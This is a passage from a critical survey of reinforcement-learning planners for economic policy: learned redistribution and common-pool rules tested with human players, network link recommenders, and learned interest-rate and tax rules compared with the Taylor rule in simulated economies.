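Their method starts with an untrained network that divides the fund at random. A group of people plays two games under this network and votes for the game they preferred. The games differ only because people behave differently in each, but the votes still give some information about which outcomes people like. The researchers train clones on these games, and this time the clones learn how to vote from the full record of each game. The network then improves by competing with copies of itself for the clones' votes. New people play under the improved network, and the cycle repeats.

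The researchers stopped after seven cycles, when new versions no longer won many more simulated votes than the previous ones. They had used 1,242 games, about a quarter as many as the original method used, and the study had cost about $40,000.

The second network learned a rule much like the earlier one, including the harsh penalty for people who give little. This penalty grew during training. If the poorer players have 8 coins and give 2 each, while the richer player gives nothing, the fourth version of the rule pays her about 17 per cent of the fund and the seventh pays her 6 per cent. The similarity between the two networks' rules suggests that the penalty did not come from training against the liberal egalitarian rule, which the second network was not tested against until the final test. But the two networks had a similar design and were trained on the same game, so this is not fully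 independent confirmation.

In the final test, 54.3 per cent of people preferred the new rule to the liberal egalitarian one. The p-value was just under 0.06, narrowly missing the usual threshold of 0.05, though Balaguer and colleagues present the result as a win. Contributions, total earnings and inequality were about the same under both rules. The safest reading is that their method matched the best human formula without having seen it, using far less data than before.

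The cycles also let the researchers measure how quickly clones go out of date. In predicting contributions in the fourth batch of games, clones trained on the first two batches had an error 23 per cent higher than clones trained on all four. Adding the third batch cut the gap to 14 per cent. Balaguer and colleagues attribute the gap to people changing their behaviour as the rule changed. But part of it must arise simply because the clones trained on all four batches had the fourth batch in their training data.

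Repeated testing on people, unlike simulation, exposes them to unfinished rules. The first groups had to play under a rule that made no sense, which is harmless in a game but would not be in a pension system. Balaguer and colleagues accept that their method is suitable only where it is safe to try out unfinished rules. For real problems, they suggest that a designer might restrict the possible rules in advance or start with one trained in simulation.

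### How far the votes can be trusted

These experiments have a clear advantage over the AI Economist's human trial because they involved thousands of people, the researchers published the data, and their statistical tests accounted for the shared experience of the four players in each group. Participants also had money at stake, but they earned at most £8 for 20 to 30 minutes, and part of that was a fixed payment. Even if all £8 had depended on the game and built up evenly over its 34 rounds, the four rounds after the vote would have been worth less than £1. People might accept a penalty for low contributions when so little is at stake and still resist one that could cost them a month's pay.

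The participants came from two crowdsourcing websites and lived in the UK or the US. Koster and colleagues recorded no personal information, so nobody can check whether the votes varied with income, age or politics. Winning a majority of these players' votes doesn't show that most citizens of any country would favor the rule. Since the network was trained on data from similar people, a different population might have produced a different rule.

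Players also judged each rule after living under it for ten rounds, whereas voters usually judge a proposal from a description. Koster and colleagues don't know whether people would have reacted differently to an explanation of the learned rule. They also acknowledge that some players might have preferred a human referee if told which one was human.

The software assigned endowments at random, so the richer player's wealth was luck. This makes it easy to accept a rule that disregards her advantage. Someone who had earned her 10 coins through skill or effort might feel entitled to more of the fund and stop contributing sooner, but none of these experiments tested that.

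The biggest difference from taxation is that the referee knows everyone's endowment. Both the learned rule and the liberal egalitarian rule depend on this information. In Mirrlees's problem, the counterpart to endowment is skill, which the planner cannot see. If players had to report their own endowments, the richer player in the worked round could claim to have only 5 coins. Her contribution of 5 would then look like everything she had, and the liberal egalitarian rule would pay her 6.8 coins instead of 3.9.

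## Learned rules for a shared resource and for who works with whom

In the voting experiments, the common fund reset every round, so a bad round did no lasting harm. In a fishery, however, the fish that people take this year cannot breed for next year. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained a planner to manage a resource of this kind. Several of them had also worked on the voting experiments, but this time they rewarded the planner for the total number of coins that players took home, not for votes or equality. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) had already reported the main results in a preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*.

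### A pool that can run dry

Four players share a pool that starts with 200 coins, the most it can hold. In each round, the planner lends some or all of the pool to the players, who each decide how much to return and keep the rest. Returned coins grow by 40 per cent before they go back into the pool. Once the pool is empty, it stays empty. In most of the experiments a game lasted 40 rounds, but the players didn't know that.

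If the planner lends out everything, players must return five-sevenths of what they receive for the pool to refill to its previous level. Together they can then keep 57 coins a round from a full pool, or nearly 2,300 over the whole game. If they return only half, the pool shrinks by 30 per cent a round and they keep about 333 coins in total.

Even so, players are tempted to keep more, as they were under the strict egalitarian rule in the voting experiments. When the planner divides the pool equally, a player who returns a coin gets only 0.35 of a coin back in the next round.

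Koster and colleagues wrote three rules for comparison, all from one formula. If the pool holds $R$ coins and player $i$ returned $c_i$ in the previous round, the player's next offer is

$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

With $w=1$ everyone gets an equal share. With $w=0$ the shares are proportional to what players returned, and $w=0.5$ is a mixture.

Suppose each player receives 50 coins. Three return 36 each and the fourth returns nothing, so the pool refills to only 151. Under the equal rule, all four get 38 coins in the next round, and the fourth player has done best. Under the proportional rule, the other three get 50 each and the fourth gets nothing. He then has nothing to return, so he gets nothing in any later round.

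### Clones, planner and first test

The planner trained on behavioural clones, as in the voting experiments. Koster and colleagues fitted the clones to 537 games, 234 of which people had played under an early learned planner. They gave both the clones and the planner a memory of the game so far. The planner receives the size of the pool and the previous round's offers and returns, and it outputs five shares, one for each player and one to leave in the pool.

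For the first test, 640 new participants played in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each rule.

| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | With all four players still in | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned planner | 65% | 36% or 55% | just over 0.2 |

Players under the learned planner earned about 150 per cent more than under the proportional rule, which was the best of the other three. Inequality was low under the equal and mixed rules because most of those pools collapsed and nobody earned much.

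One entry in the table is uncertain because the article's wording is ambiguous. Koster and colleagues write that 65 per cent of the planner's games lasted to the end and that 55 per cent "of these" still had all four players. Read literally, this means that 36 per cent of all games ended with all four players, hardly better than under the mixed rule. But 55 per cent of the 26 games that lasted isn't a whole number, whereas 55 per cent of all 40 games is 22, so the figure may refer to all the games. The planner did not clearly beat the mixed rule on a related measure, the average number of players receiving an offer.

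In a later experiment, groups played three games in a row, each ending at random after at least 25 rounds. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third under a retrained planner and fell under the proportional rule. Players could have learned to exploit the planner as they came to understand it better, but they didn't. However, the instructions differed, because players under the proportional rule read that the pool would last if everyone kept 29 per cent and that anyone who kept more might earn more than the others.

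### Cutting people off and letting them back in

The learned planner shared the pool more equally when it was full, and when it was low, favoured those who returned more. To check that the pool's size caused this, the researchers gave the planner false figures for the size in games with clones. Its offers became harsher when the figure was low and more generous when it was high.

A player who returned too little typically received nothing for one to five rounds. The planner then made a fairly large offer, which gave the player enough to take part again. The researchers compare this to strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that punish quickly and forgive quickly.

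They also argue that the planner coaxes people into returning more. Their evidence is that its offers are more closely related to what players return in the same round than to what they returned in the round before. This evidence is weaker, because nobody can return more than they have received, so a large offer makes a large return possible whether or not it changes anyone's attitude.

Koster and colleagues also trained a version of the planner without memory, and it did almost as well. This result, which they mention only in their methods, suggests that the planner's strategy is simpler than its design. Most of the information it needs is in the current pool and the last round, which should make the rule easier to write down.

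### Writing the rule down

To do so, the researchers kept their own formula but let $w$ depend on the pool:

$$w=\left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{k}$$

They tried about a hundred values of $k$ on the clones and kept the one with the highest earnings, which was 22. With an exponent that large, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full:

| Coins in pool | Weight on equal shares | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
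|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 |
| 190 | 32% | 15 |
| 180 | 10% | 4 |
| 160 | 0.7% | 0.3 |

In the earlier example, the pool fell to 151 coins, so the fourth player would get almost nothing in the next round. If the others then returned 45 coins each, the pool would reach 189 and he would be offered about 14. The formula therefore produces a short exclusion followed by a usable offer, without any instruction to punish or forgive. Smaller exponents worked less well with the clones because excluded players came back too early, with offers too small to be useful.

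Koster and colleagues tested this written rule against the learned planner and the proportional rule, with 40 groups for each. The written rule and the planner both produced higher earnings than the proportional rule and did not differ significantly from each other. The written rule produced less inequality than the other two.

They then trained new clones on 990 games, including games under both the planner and its hand-made copy, the written rule, and trained a new planner on these clones. The new planner was trained to raise earnings, and in a comparison with 80 groups each, it produced somewhat higher earnings than the written rule. The written rule again produced a more equal result.

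Players nevertheless rated the written rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging contributions, and they were more willing to play under it again. But players under the written rule read an explanation of how offers depended on the pool, while players under the network learned only that it was meant to make everyone as much money as possible. Each group also played under only one of the two, so nobody chose between them. The ratings may show that people like a rule that has been explained to them, which is an advantage of rules that can be explained. They are poor evidence that people would prefer the written rule's payouts if neither rule were explained.

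Using such a rule outside the laboratory would require a good measurement of the resource. In the game, everyone knows that the pool holds 190 coins. A fisheries agency has to estimate its stock, and if it underestimated a full stock by a tenth, the weight on equal shares would drop from 100 per cent to 10 per cent. The planner also decides how much each player may handle. With many shared resources, nobody has that power, and people take what they can reach. The stakes were small, as in the voting experiments. At 0.8p a coin, a player who went five rounds without a sustainable share would lose less than 60p.

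### Choosing people's neighbours

A planner can also influence cooperation by recommending who should be linked to whom, without taking or giving anyone money. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a planner that makes only these recommendations.

Sixteen players form a network. In each of 15 rounds, a player either cooperates with all of her neighbours or defects. Cooperating costs her 5 cents per neighbour and gives each neighbour 10 cents. With five neighbours, four of whom cooperate, she earns 15 cents if she cooperates and 40 if she defects. After each round, the planner uses the network and everyone's last choice to recommend which links to add and which to break, and players can refuse.

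The planner trained on simulated players much simpler than the clones in the pool game. After the first round, a simulated player cooperates with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 s+\beta_2 n+\beta_3 r+\theta)}}$$

where $s$ is the number of neighbours, $n$ is how many of them cooperate, $r$ is the proportion who do, and $\theta$ is the player's own disposition. McKee and colleagues fitted these numbers to games that people had played without the learned planner.

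The researchers compared the planner with three alternatives. One never changed the network, and another recommended random changes. The third, based on earlier research, separated defectors from cooperators and linked cooperators to one another. In round one, an average of 69.5 per cent of players cooperated across the four conditions.

| Links | People (groups) | Cooperation in the last round |
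|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 176 (11) | 42.8% |
| Random changes | 208 (13) | 57.0% |
| Cooperators grouped together | 176 (11) | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 208 (13) | 77.7% |

Cooperation rose over the game only under the learned planner. Each condition had only eleven to thirteen groups, but the differences were large and statistically significant.

The planner recommended almost every possible link between two cooperators and advised breaking almost every link between two defectors. It recommended some links between cooperators and defectors and advised breaking others. It often recommended these mixed links early in the game, then became more protective of the cooperators. Defectors ended up at the edge of the network with few neighbours, nearly all of whom cooperated.

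The older method of grouping cooperators together gradually removed defectors' financial advantage, which is how it is supposed to persuade them to cooperate. Under the learned planner, however, defectors' average payoff never fell below that of cooperators. McKee and colleagues conclude that money explains only part of what players did, and suggest that a sense of fairness and a wish to conform probably explain some of the rest.

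### Why one planner punishes and the other doesn't

The planner in the pool game cuts defectors off, whereas the one in the network game surrounds them with cooperators and lets them profit. This is partly because defectors do more harm in the pool game. A player who keeps 50 coins removes 70 from the next round's pool, and if enough players do this, the game ends for everyone. In the network game, a defector with three cooperating neighbours costs them 15 cents in total and destroys nothing they will need later. Moving him to the edge of the network limits the damage, so the group can be patient with him.

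The simulated players may also explain some of the difference. In the network game, their cooperation depends on who is around them. Their formula has no term for income, so the prospect of earning less by defecting doesn't affect them. A planner trained on such players could not have discovered that threatening people's income works, even if it does. The clones in the pool game learned from how people behaved, including after being cut off, so their planner could at least find out what exclusion achieves. The human trial confirms that the conciliatory approach works in the network game, but not that it works better than a well-designed threat.

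McKee and colleagues also wrote their planner's strategy as a simple rule that uses only the two players' last choices and the round number. For a link between a cooperator and a defector, for example, the chance that the rule recommends breaking it rises from 4.8 per cent in the first round to 72.2 per cent in the last. In a test with 224 people in 14 groups, the rule raised cooperation about as much as the neural network had.

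Players under both versions had many more links than players in the other conditions, which might itself have increased cooperation. The researchers therefore tried one planner that matched the number of links but ignored people's choices, and another that linked as many people as possible. Cooperation fell under both, so having many links is not enough. But the planner that ignored choices also no longer favoured links between cooperators or separated defectors from one another. Nobody tested a version that kept both of these features and dropped only the kindness to defectors, so how much that kindness contributed is unknown.

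Tacchetti and colleagues warn that using opaque algorithms to shape who interacts with whom is risky, and give the polarised opinions on social media as an example of a side effect. This risk may be easy to overlook because recommending links sounds milder than setting taxes, especially when people can refuse. One part of the learned strategy would be alarming outside a game, because a system that reliably separates people it has labelled uncooperative could also keep dissatisfied employees from finding one another.

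### Readable rules for many overlapping pools

People who share irrigation channels or local budgets belong to several groups at once, and some belong to many more than others. A model with a single pool shared by four people leaves this out. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates a network of 50 individuals, each at the centre of a small pool shared with their neighbours. Cooperators pay into their own pool and their neighbours' pools, the pools grow by up to 50 per cent, and the planner divides each pool among its members. Individuals who become too poor can no longer cooperate.

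Equal division reduced cooperation to almost zero, and proportional division kept it at about half, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. The learned planner brought cooperation close to 100 per cent and lowered the Gini coefficient to about 0.3 on networks where a few individuals have very many neighbours.

Without help, the planner could not learn this, and cooperation averaged 5 per cent over eight training runs. It succeeded only when it began by imitating a set of hand-written rules that included the one Koster and colleagues had extracted from their neural network, which worked in seven runs out of eight. With only the equal and proportional rules to imitate, it failed every time.

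Oin and colleagues then approximated their planner by mixing three simple ways to divide a pool: equally, in proportion to contributions, or all to the individual at its centre. Their first version chose the mixture based on the average wealth of the pool's members. It worked when everyone had the same number of neighbours but did poorly otherwise. The second version also used the central individual's number of neighbours. It sometimes gave more to central individuals who were poorly connected, mostly divided pools in proportion to contributions around those who were moderately connected, and divided wealthy pools more equally around the best connected.

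The second version held up better than the neural network it came from when both were run on new networks for 20,000 steps, rather than the 200 used in training. The neural network did well at first on some of the new networks, but later its results got worse and inequality rose. A plausible reason is that it had also learned peculiarities of its training networks, which the second version removed by averaging. The first version failed because it left out something essential when it simplified.

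The second version of the rule is only relatively readable. It is a table with 46 rows, one for each combination of connectedness and wealth, and every row contains three weights. The components are easy to understand, but few people could say from memory what they were owed. The rule also hasn't been tested with human participants, which Oin and colleagues leave to future work. The simulated individuals tend to copy whichever neighbours earned more, and McKee and colleagues' results suggest that this is an incomplete description of people.

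### Whose design is a copied rule?

If the written rule for the common pool were adopted, it would be hard to say that an AI had designed it. Before they trained any planner, the researchers had already chosen to mix equal and proportional shares, and had chosen a formula for mixing them. They found the exponent through an ordinary search on the clones. The ideas they took from the neural network were that the mixture should depend on how full the pool is and that exclusion should be temporary.

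That idea is useful, though someone who studied fisheries might have proposed it without a computer. All three of the original hand-written rules ignored the size of the pool, so the first experiment compared the planner with a rather weak set of human ideas. The later experiments were fairer to human design, and in them a one-line formula did about as well as the network. Koster and colleagues write of "informing, rather than replacing, human policymakers", which describes their written rule better than the planner.

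The clones may have been just as valuable. They predicted fairly well how people would behave under the written rule, although they had never seen a game played under it. A researcher with such clones can test a hundred ideas from any source in an afternoon. But a source of hypotheses can still be biased, as it was when the simulated players could not respond to lost income. Writing down a planner's strategy makes its behavior easier to examine, but doesn't show which strategies training ruled out from the start.

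Matching results don't prove that the formula works the same way as the planner, because people could write down only the patterns they noticed. The retrained planner's slightly higher earnings mean that it was doing something the formula doesn't, and nobody has identified what. Anyone who adopts the formula gives up those earnings in return for more equality and a rule that is easy to amend. But if a committee amended the rule, for example by lowering the exponent or guaranteeing every player a minimum offer, the trials of the old rule would no longer be direct evidence for the new one.

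## Interest rates and fiscal rules learned from macroeconomic models

In the common-pool experiments, a one-line formula did about as well as a neural network. Central banks have had a one-line formula for interest rates, the Taylor rule, since 1993, and it is an obvious benchmark for programs trained to set rates. Several researchers have trained programs that beat it in simulation, but the size of the gain depends mostly on what they assumed about the economy.

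### Setting a rate as a control problem

In a control problem, someone observes the state of a system and takes actions to keep a loss small. For a central bank, the state is usually inflation and the output gap, which is the percentage by which the economy produces more or less than it can sustain. The action is the short-term interest rate. A higher rate makes borrowing more expensive, so people spend less, and output and inflation fall some months later. With a 2 per cent inflation target, a common loss is

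$$L=\tfrac12(\pi-2)^2+\tfrac12x^2$$

where $\pi$ is inflation and $x$ the output gap. If inflation is 4 per cent and output is 1 per cent above its sustainable level, the loss is 2.5.

The economist John Taylor proposed the best-known rule for choosing the rate $i$:

$$i=r^*+\pi^*+1.5(\pi-\pi^*)+0.5x$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the inflation target and $r^*$ is the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation) that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Taylor set both at 2 per cent. With inflation at 4 per cent and an output gap of 1, the rule gives 2 + 2 + 3 + 0.5 = 7.5 per cent. The real rate is then 3.5 per cent, so borrowing is more expensive than usual. If the coefficient on inflation were below 1, higher inflation would make borrowing cheaper in real terms, just when the central bank wanted to discourage it.

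When the economy's equations are linear and the loss is quadratic, economists can calculate the best rule exactly. They then don't need reinforcement learning, as Flak (2025) notes in *Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy*. Learning becomes more useful when the equations aren't linear, for instance because the interest rate cannot fall below zero or inflation behaves differently in booms and slumps.

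### Two economies from the same data

In *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021) trained artificial central banks on two simulated versions of the US economy. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, published the study as a discussion paper. The data run from mid-1987, when Alan Greenspan became chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), to mid-2007, just before the financial crisis.

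Both versions predict the output gap and inflation from recent values of the gap, inflation and the interest rate. The linear version has one equation for the gap and one for inflation, with a fixed weight on each input. The other version replaces these equations with two small neural networks, so the effect of one input can depend on the level of another. The networks fit the data better, with an average squared error 25 per cent lower.

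The artificial central bank then set rates in simulated histories of up to 50 quarters, with random shocks. Its reward was the negative of the loss above, with an extra penalty for large misses. The researchers trained both simple linear rules and neural-network rules. The linear ones are easy to compare with the Taylor rule and with the "balanced approach", a variant that responds twice as strongly to the output gap:

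| Rule | Formula | Rate at 4% inflation, gap of +1 | Rate at 1% inflation, gap of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 1 + 1.5π + 0.5x | 7.5% | 1.0% |
| Balanced approach | 1 + 1.5π + x | 8.0% | 0% |
| Learned in linear economy | 1.14 + 2.54π + 0.42x | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| Learned in neural-network economy | 0.86 + 1.35π + 0.78x | 7.0% | 0% |

The two rules were learned from the same twenty years of data and with the same goal, but at 4 per cent inflation the interest rates they set differ by almost 5 percentage points.

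To score the rules, Hinterlang and Tänzer reran the years from 1987 to 2007 in each simulated economy, with each rule in place of the Fed's decisions:

| | Loss in linear economy | Loss in neural-network economy |
|---|---|---|
| What the Fed did | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Taylor rule | 1.96 | 7.36 |
| Balanced approach | 2.21 | 1.29 |
| Best learned linear rule | 1.80 | 1.18 |
| Best learned neural-network rule | not tested | 1.04 |

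The paper's headline result is that the neural-network rules reduced the loss by over 43 per cent compared with actual policy, but this holds only in the neural-network economy. In the linear economy, the best learned rule reduced the loss by about 6 per cent.

The Taylor rule's loss of 7.36 is a reason to doubt the neural-network economy. The rule is known for describing what the Fed did quite well, so it is hard to believe that following it would have been almost four times as bad as the Fed's own policy. The loss is so high because, in the fitted networks, a higher interest rate raises inflation when output is below its sustainable level. Hinterlang and Tänzer were surprised by this and suggest that it reflects the 1990s, when output recovered while inflation fell, partly because computer technology became cheaper.

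This feature can make a sensible rule perform badly. Early in the simulated 1990s, inflation was about 3 per cent and the output gap about −2, so the Taylor rule set a rate of 4.5 per cent and the balanced approach 3.5. The higher rate raised inflation, and higher inflation then reduced output further, moving the economy away from both targets. The learned rules avoided this, but they had adapted to a coincidence if the pattern came from cheap computers.

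Even if the simulator is right, most of the improvement doesn't require machine learning. The balanced approach, a rule people wrote by hand, achieves 71 per cent of the best network's reduction in loss. The researchers also scored the rules on the same years they had used to fit the simulator, so the results don't show how the rules would do in other years.

The best neural-network rule also behaves strangely in a boom. When inflation is above target, it sets a lower interest rate if output is above its sustainable level than if output is at that level. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest that its training may never have included such conditions, since inflation in their data never exceeded 4.2 per cent.

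Hinterlang and Tänzer accept that the Lucas critique applies to these scores, because the equations stay the same when the rule changes. They expect its effect to be small, since the Fed was implicitly targeting inflation throughout the period.

### The check in eleven other models

To see whether the rules depended too much on their own simulators, the researchers tried the linear ones in 11 models that other economists had built. In most of these models, households and firms look ahead and take the central bank's rule into account, so their behaviour can change with it. The table shows how much inflation and output varied under each rule, averaged over the models, with the Taylor rule set at 1:

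| Rule | Variation in inflation and output |
|---|---|
| Learned in linear economy, current values only | 0.88 |
| Learned in linear economy, with previous quarter | 0.79 |
| Learned in neural-network economy, current values only | 1.11 |
| Learned in neural-network economy, with previous quarter | 0.81 |
| Balanced approach | 0.96 |

Three of the four rules beat the Taylor rule on this measure, and Hinterlang and Tänzer conclude that their rules are robust. But the best linear rule in the neural-network economy became the worst in the table. The rules that also took account of the previous quarter did better here, though they had done slightly worse in the simulators where they were trained.

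This check did not include the neural-network rules, which produced the most impressive result, the 43 per cent, so that result has the least outside support. The 11 models are linear or use linear approximations, and testing a nonlinear rule in them would have required much more complicated calculations.

### When people stop believing the target

Flak, an economist at the University of St. Gallen, built a nonlinear economy that is easier to interpret. His draft paper uses US data from 1969 to 2024 and, like the Bundesbank study, keeps the equations fixed under every rule. The nonlinearity is in what people expect inflation to be:

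$$\text{expected inflation}=(1-\vartheta)\times 2+\vartheta\times\text{last quarter's inflation}$$

When inflation was above 2 per cent last quarter, $\vartheta$ jumps almost immediately to 0.77, but when it was a little below, $\vartheta$ stays close to zero. After inflation of 4 per cent people expect about 3.5 per cent, while after inflation of 1 per cent they expect about 1.9 per cent. People therefore lose confidence in the target when inflation is too high but not when it is too low.

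Before using this economy, Flak tested the learning method in a simplified one for which he could derive the best rule. The learned rule's typical inflation miss was 0.2 per cent larger than the best rule's, while a Taylor rule's was 2.7 per cent larger. The method can evidently find a good nonlinear rule when one exists.

In the full economy, the bank also had to avoid abrupt changes in the interest rate. The learned rule's loss was 11 per cent lower than the Taylor rule's, even though the Taylor rule used the true value of $r^*$, which the learned rule couldn't observe. When Flak searched for the Taylor coefficients that worked best in this economy, the difference shrank to about 6 per cent, and it was only about 0.5 per cent if changes in the interest rate didn't count. Most of the advantage therefore came from moving rates more smoothly, which the original Taylor rule doesn't try to do.

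The advantage also depended on how expectations worked:

| How people form expectations | Learned rule's loss, with Taylor rule at 1 |
|---|---|
| Constant $\vartheta$ | 1.00 |
| Version that best fits the data | 0.89 |
| $\vartheta$ rises gradually and can approach 1 | 0.51 |

The best-fitting version explains survey forecasts only about 1 per cent better than the constant version. The data therefore barely distinguish an economy where the learned rule is clearly better from one where it has no advantage.

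Flak also trained the bank with less information. Without $r^*$, its loss rose by 21 per cent, and when it couldn't observe the output gap either, its loss was twice as high as with full information. This is a problem for real central banks, because the output gap is hard to measure in real time and economists revise their estimates for years. Flak didn't test a bank that observes the gap with errors, and left that to later work.

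The learned rule tended to keep output slightly below its sustainable level, apparently to guard against outbreaks of inflation. In one simulated history of about 75 quarters, output averaged 1.1 per cent below that level and inflation averaged 2.6 per cent, compared with 0.7 and 3.0 per cent under the Taylor rule. The lower output would leave some people out of work, and a loss function based on national averages does not identify them.

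When given the real data available at the time, the learned rule made recommendations for 1965 to 2020 that had a correlation of 0.87 with the Fed's decisions, compared with 0.77 for the Taylor rule. This makes the rule look reasonable but isn't evidence that it is better than the Fed. The correlation also depends on the estimate of the output gap used, and Flak chose one whose average and variability resembled those in the simulator. With estimates that differed markedly from the simulator's, the correlation fell below the Taylor rule's.

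In a first experiment with FRB/US, the large model that the Fed uses to analyse policy, a learned rule had a loss 5 per cent lower than the Taylor rule's. It controlled inflation better but changed interest rates more sharply and let unemployment move further from its normal level.

### Nine methods and an uncertain winner

The choice of learning algorithm may matter less than the choice of economic model. Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025) compared nine approaches in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, a project for a Stanford University course. They fitted a linear model of the economy to US data from 1955 to 2025. Every quarter, each program could lower the interest rate by half a point, hold it or raise it. Tabular Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, had the best average score.

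Tabular Q-learning uses a table of estimates of the total future reward from each possible move in each situation. The researchers divided inflation, unemployment, the output gap and the interest rate into ranges, which gave 1,512 combinations, each with an estimate for each of the three moves. After a move, the program shifts the estimate for that move a tenth of the way towards the sum of the reward it just received and the highest estimate for the new situation.

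The scores are total rewards over simulated histories of up to 20 years, so numbers closer to zero are better:

| Method | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning | −615 | 310 |
| Deep Q-network (a neural network instead of a table) | −681 | 438 |
| Taylor rule | −683 | 502 |
| Never changing the rate | −715 | 409 |
| SARSA (a close relative of Q-learning) | −786 | 447 |

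Q-learning scores 68 points higher than the Taylor rule on average, but scores under either rule typically vary by several hundred points from one history to the next. If the scores follow a bell curve and the histories are independent, a single history under Q-learning would outscore a single history under the Taylor rule only about 55 per cent of the time.

Running more histories makes the averages more precise, but the researchers ran only 100 to 200 for each method. With that many, the lead is 1.1 to 1.6 times its standard error, and researchers usually look for about 2 times before they rule out chance. Picking the best of many methods also makes it more likely that the top method won by luck. Wang and colleagues write that Q-learning was "significantly" better, but they also calculate that the difference between the top two methods is negligible relative to the spread.

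This economy also seems to be an undemanding test, because a bank that never changes its interest rate scores within 5 per cent of one that follows the Taylor rule. Since the economy is linear and the loss quadratic, the researchers could have calculated the best possible rule, at least for a bank free to choose any rate. Including it would have shown how much room for improvement there was.

One comparison is also unfair to Taylor's rule. The researchers tested a second version with a stronger response to inflation, which they say matches the literature. But their formula already raises the interest rate one for one with inflation before they add a coefficient of 1.5, so the total response is 2.5, well above Taylor's 1.5. This version scored worse than the original.

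Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the main limitation is that they trained and tested every program in the same fixed economy. The ranking reflects how well each method solves that one problem, so it doesn't show how the methods would perform if the economy changed.

### A household that learns instead

In these three studies, only the central bank learns. But in *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model*, a Bank of England working paper by Chen, Cont and colleagues (2025), the interest-rate and tax rules stay fixed while a household learns how much to spend, save and work. The paper examines how people might come to behave under a given rule and doesn't recommend one.

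The economy can settle at either of two inflation rates, the target of 4 per cent a year or a trap of about 0.6 per cent. Both exist because interest rates can't fall below zero, so a rule that responds strongly to inflation near the target must respond weakly when rates are already very low. In an older theory of learning, where people forecast by averaging past data, the tax rule determines which of the two inflation rates they can learn.

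The reinforcement-learning household could learn both the target and the trap under every combination of rules that the researchers tried. When the interest-rate rule responded strongly to inflation, the household usually ended at the target, even though it was slightly better off in the trap. Chen and colleagues conclude that an economy could end up in more states than economists had thought. A central bank that relied on the older theory to rule out a bad outcome could therefore be wrong.

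The household learned very slowly. Most of the experiments ran for 1.5 million steps of one quarter each, or 375,000 years of experience for one household. Chen and colleagues say learning need not be so slow if it represents a society learning together. The household also tended to drift away from the best behaviour after finding it, because it could not detect that it had done so. To prevent this, the software fixed the household's choices once they came within 0.01 per cent of the right values.

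This is a problem for planners that judge a rule after people have adjusted to it, because this household stayed at its best response only when the software kept it there.

### Taxes for ten thousand households

An interest-rate rule can work with national averages, but a tax planner needs to know who is rich and who is poor. Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a tax simulator, *TaxAI*, on the Bewley-Aiyagari model, which economists often use to study inequality. Its households differ in productivity and wealth. Their productivity changes unpredictably, and a few temporarily become highly productive "superstars". Households can save for bad years but can't borrow.

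The simulation includes up to 10,000 households, compared with ten in the AI Economist's trading economy. Each household decides how much to work and save. The government sets five numbers: two for income tax, two for wealth tax and one for public spending. Its goal can be economic growth, equality, total welfare or a mix of these.

The two income-tax numbers produce a whole schedule. If $z$ is income, the tax is

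$$T(z)=z-(1-\tau)\frac{z^{1-\xi}}{1-\xi}$$

and the marginal rate is $1-(1-\tau)z^{-\xi}$. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.3, $\xi$ is 0.2 and average income counts as 1. The marginal rate is then 8 per cent at a quarter of average income, 30 per cent at the average and 47 per cent at four times the average. If $\xi$ is zero, everyone pays a flat 30 per cent. The planner has much less to learn than one that sets seven separate rates, but it cannot choose a schedule like the AI Economist's, which taxed a middle band more heavily than the incomes on either side.

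To keep the problem manageable, Mi and colleagues give the government only the wage rate and the average wealth, income and productivity of two groups, the richest 10 per cent and the poorest 50 per cent. It receives no direct information about the 40 per cent in between. If these households started to struggle, this could be detected only through the wage rate or effects on the other two groups.

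Mi and colleagues tested two traditional methods and seven forms of multi-agent reinforcement learning, and report that the learning methods did better. They also found that households learned to avoid tax, as the AI Economist's high earners did by bunching their income. They call *TaxAI* the most realistic simulator for optimal tax policy, but they compare it with only two others, both also built for reinforcement learning. *TaxAI* uses a standard economic model and real data, which makes its results easier for economists to check.

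With so many households, it is impractical for each to learn how every other will behave. In a mean-field model, each household responds only to the overall distribution of households, which no single household can noticeably change. In 2024, some of the same researchers combined this idea with a Stackelberg game in which the government is the leader.

A mean-field model is better suited than a four-agent model to a tax on millions of people, but it leaves out any actor large enough to influence the economy on its own, such as a dominant employer or a bank that is too big to fail.

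### Why predictability can matter more than cleverness

Central banks already use formulas, but only as advice. The Fed includes the Taylor rule and the balanced-approach rule in its reports, but its committee still votes on the interest rate. Jerome Powell, later the Fed's chairman, said in 2017 that he could think of no critical and complex human activity that could safely be reduced to a simple equation. Flak hopes a learned rule will one day be another input to such decisions. Wang and colleagues say current methods are not ready to guide policy directly.

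The central banks that published two of these studies have not endorsed their use either. The 2025 Bank of England paper includes a notice that the paper cannot be taken to state the Bank's policy, and the Bundesbank paper has a similar one.

One reason for caution is that monetary policy works partly through what people expect. Suppose output rises one point above its normal level for every point by which inflation exceeds expectations. The central bank wants inflation of 2 per cent and output 2 points above normal, and its loss is the sum of the squared deviations from these two targets.

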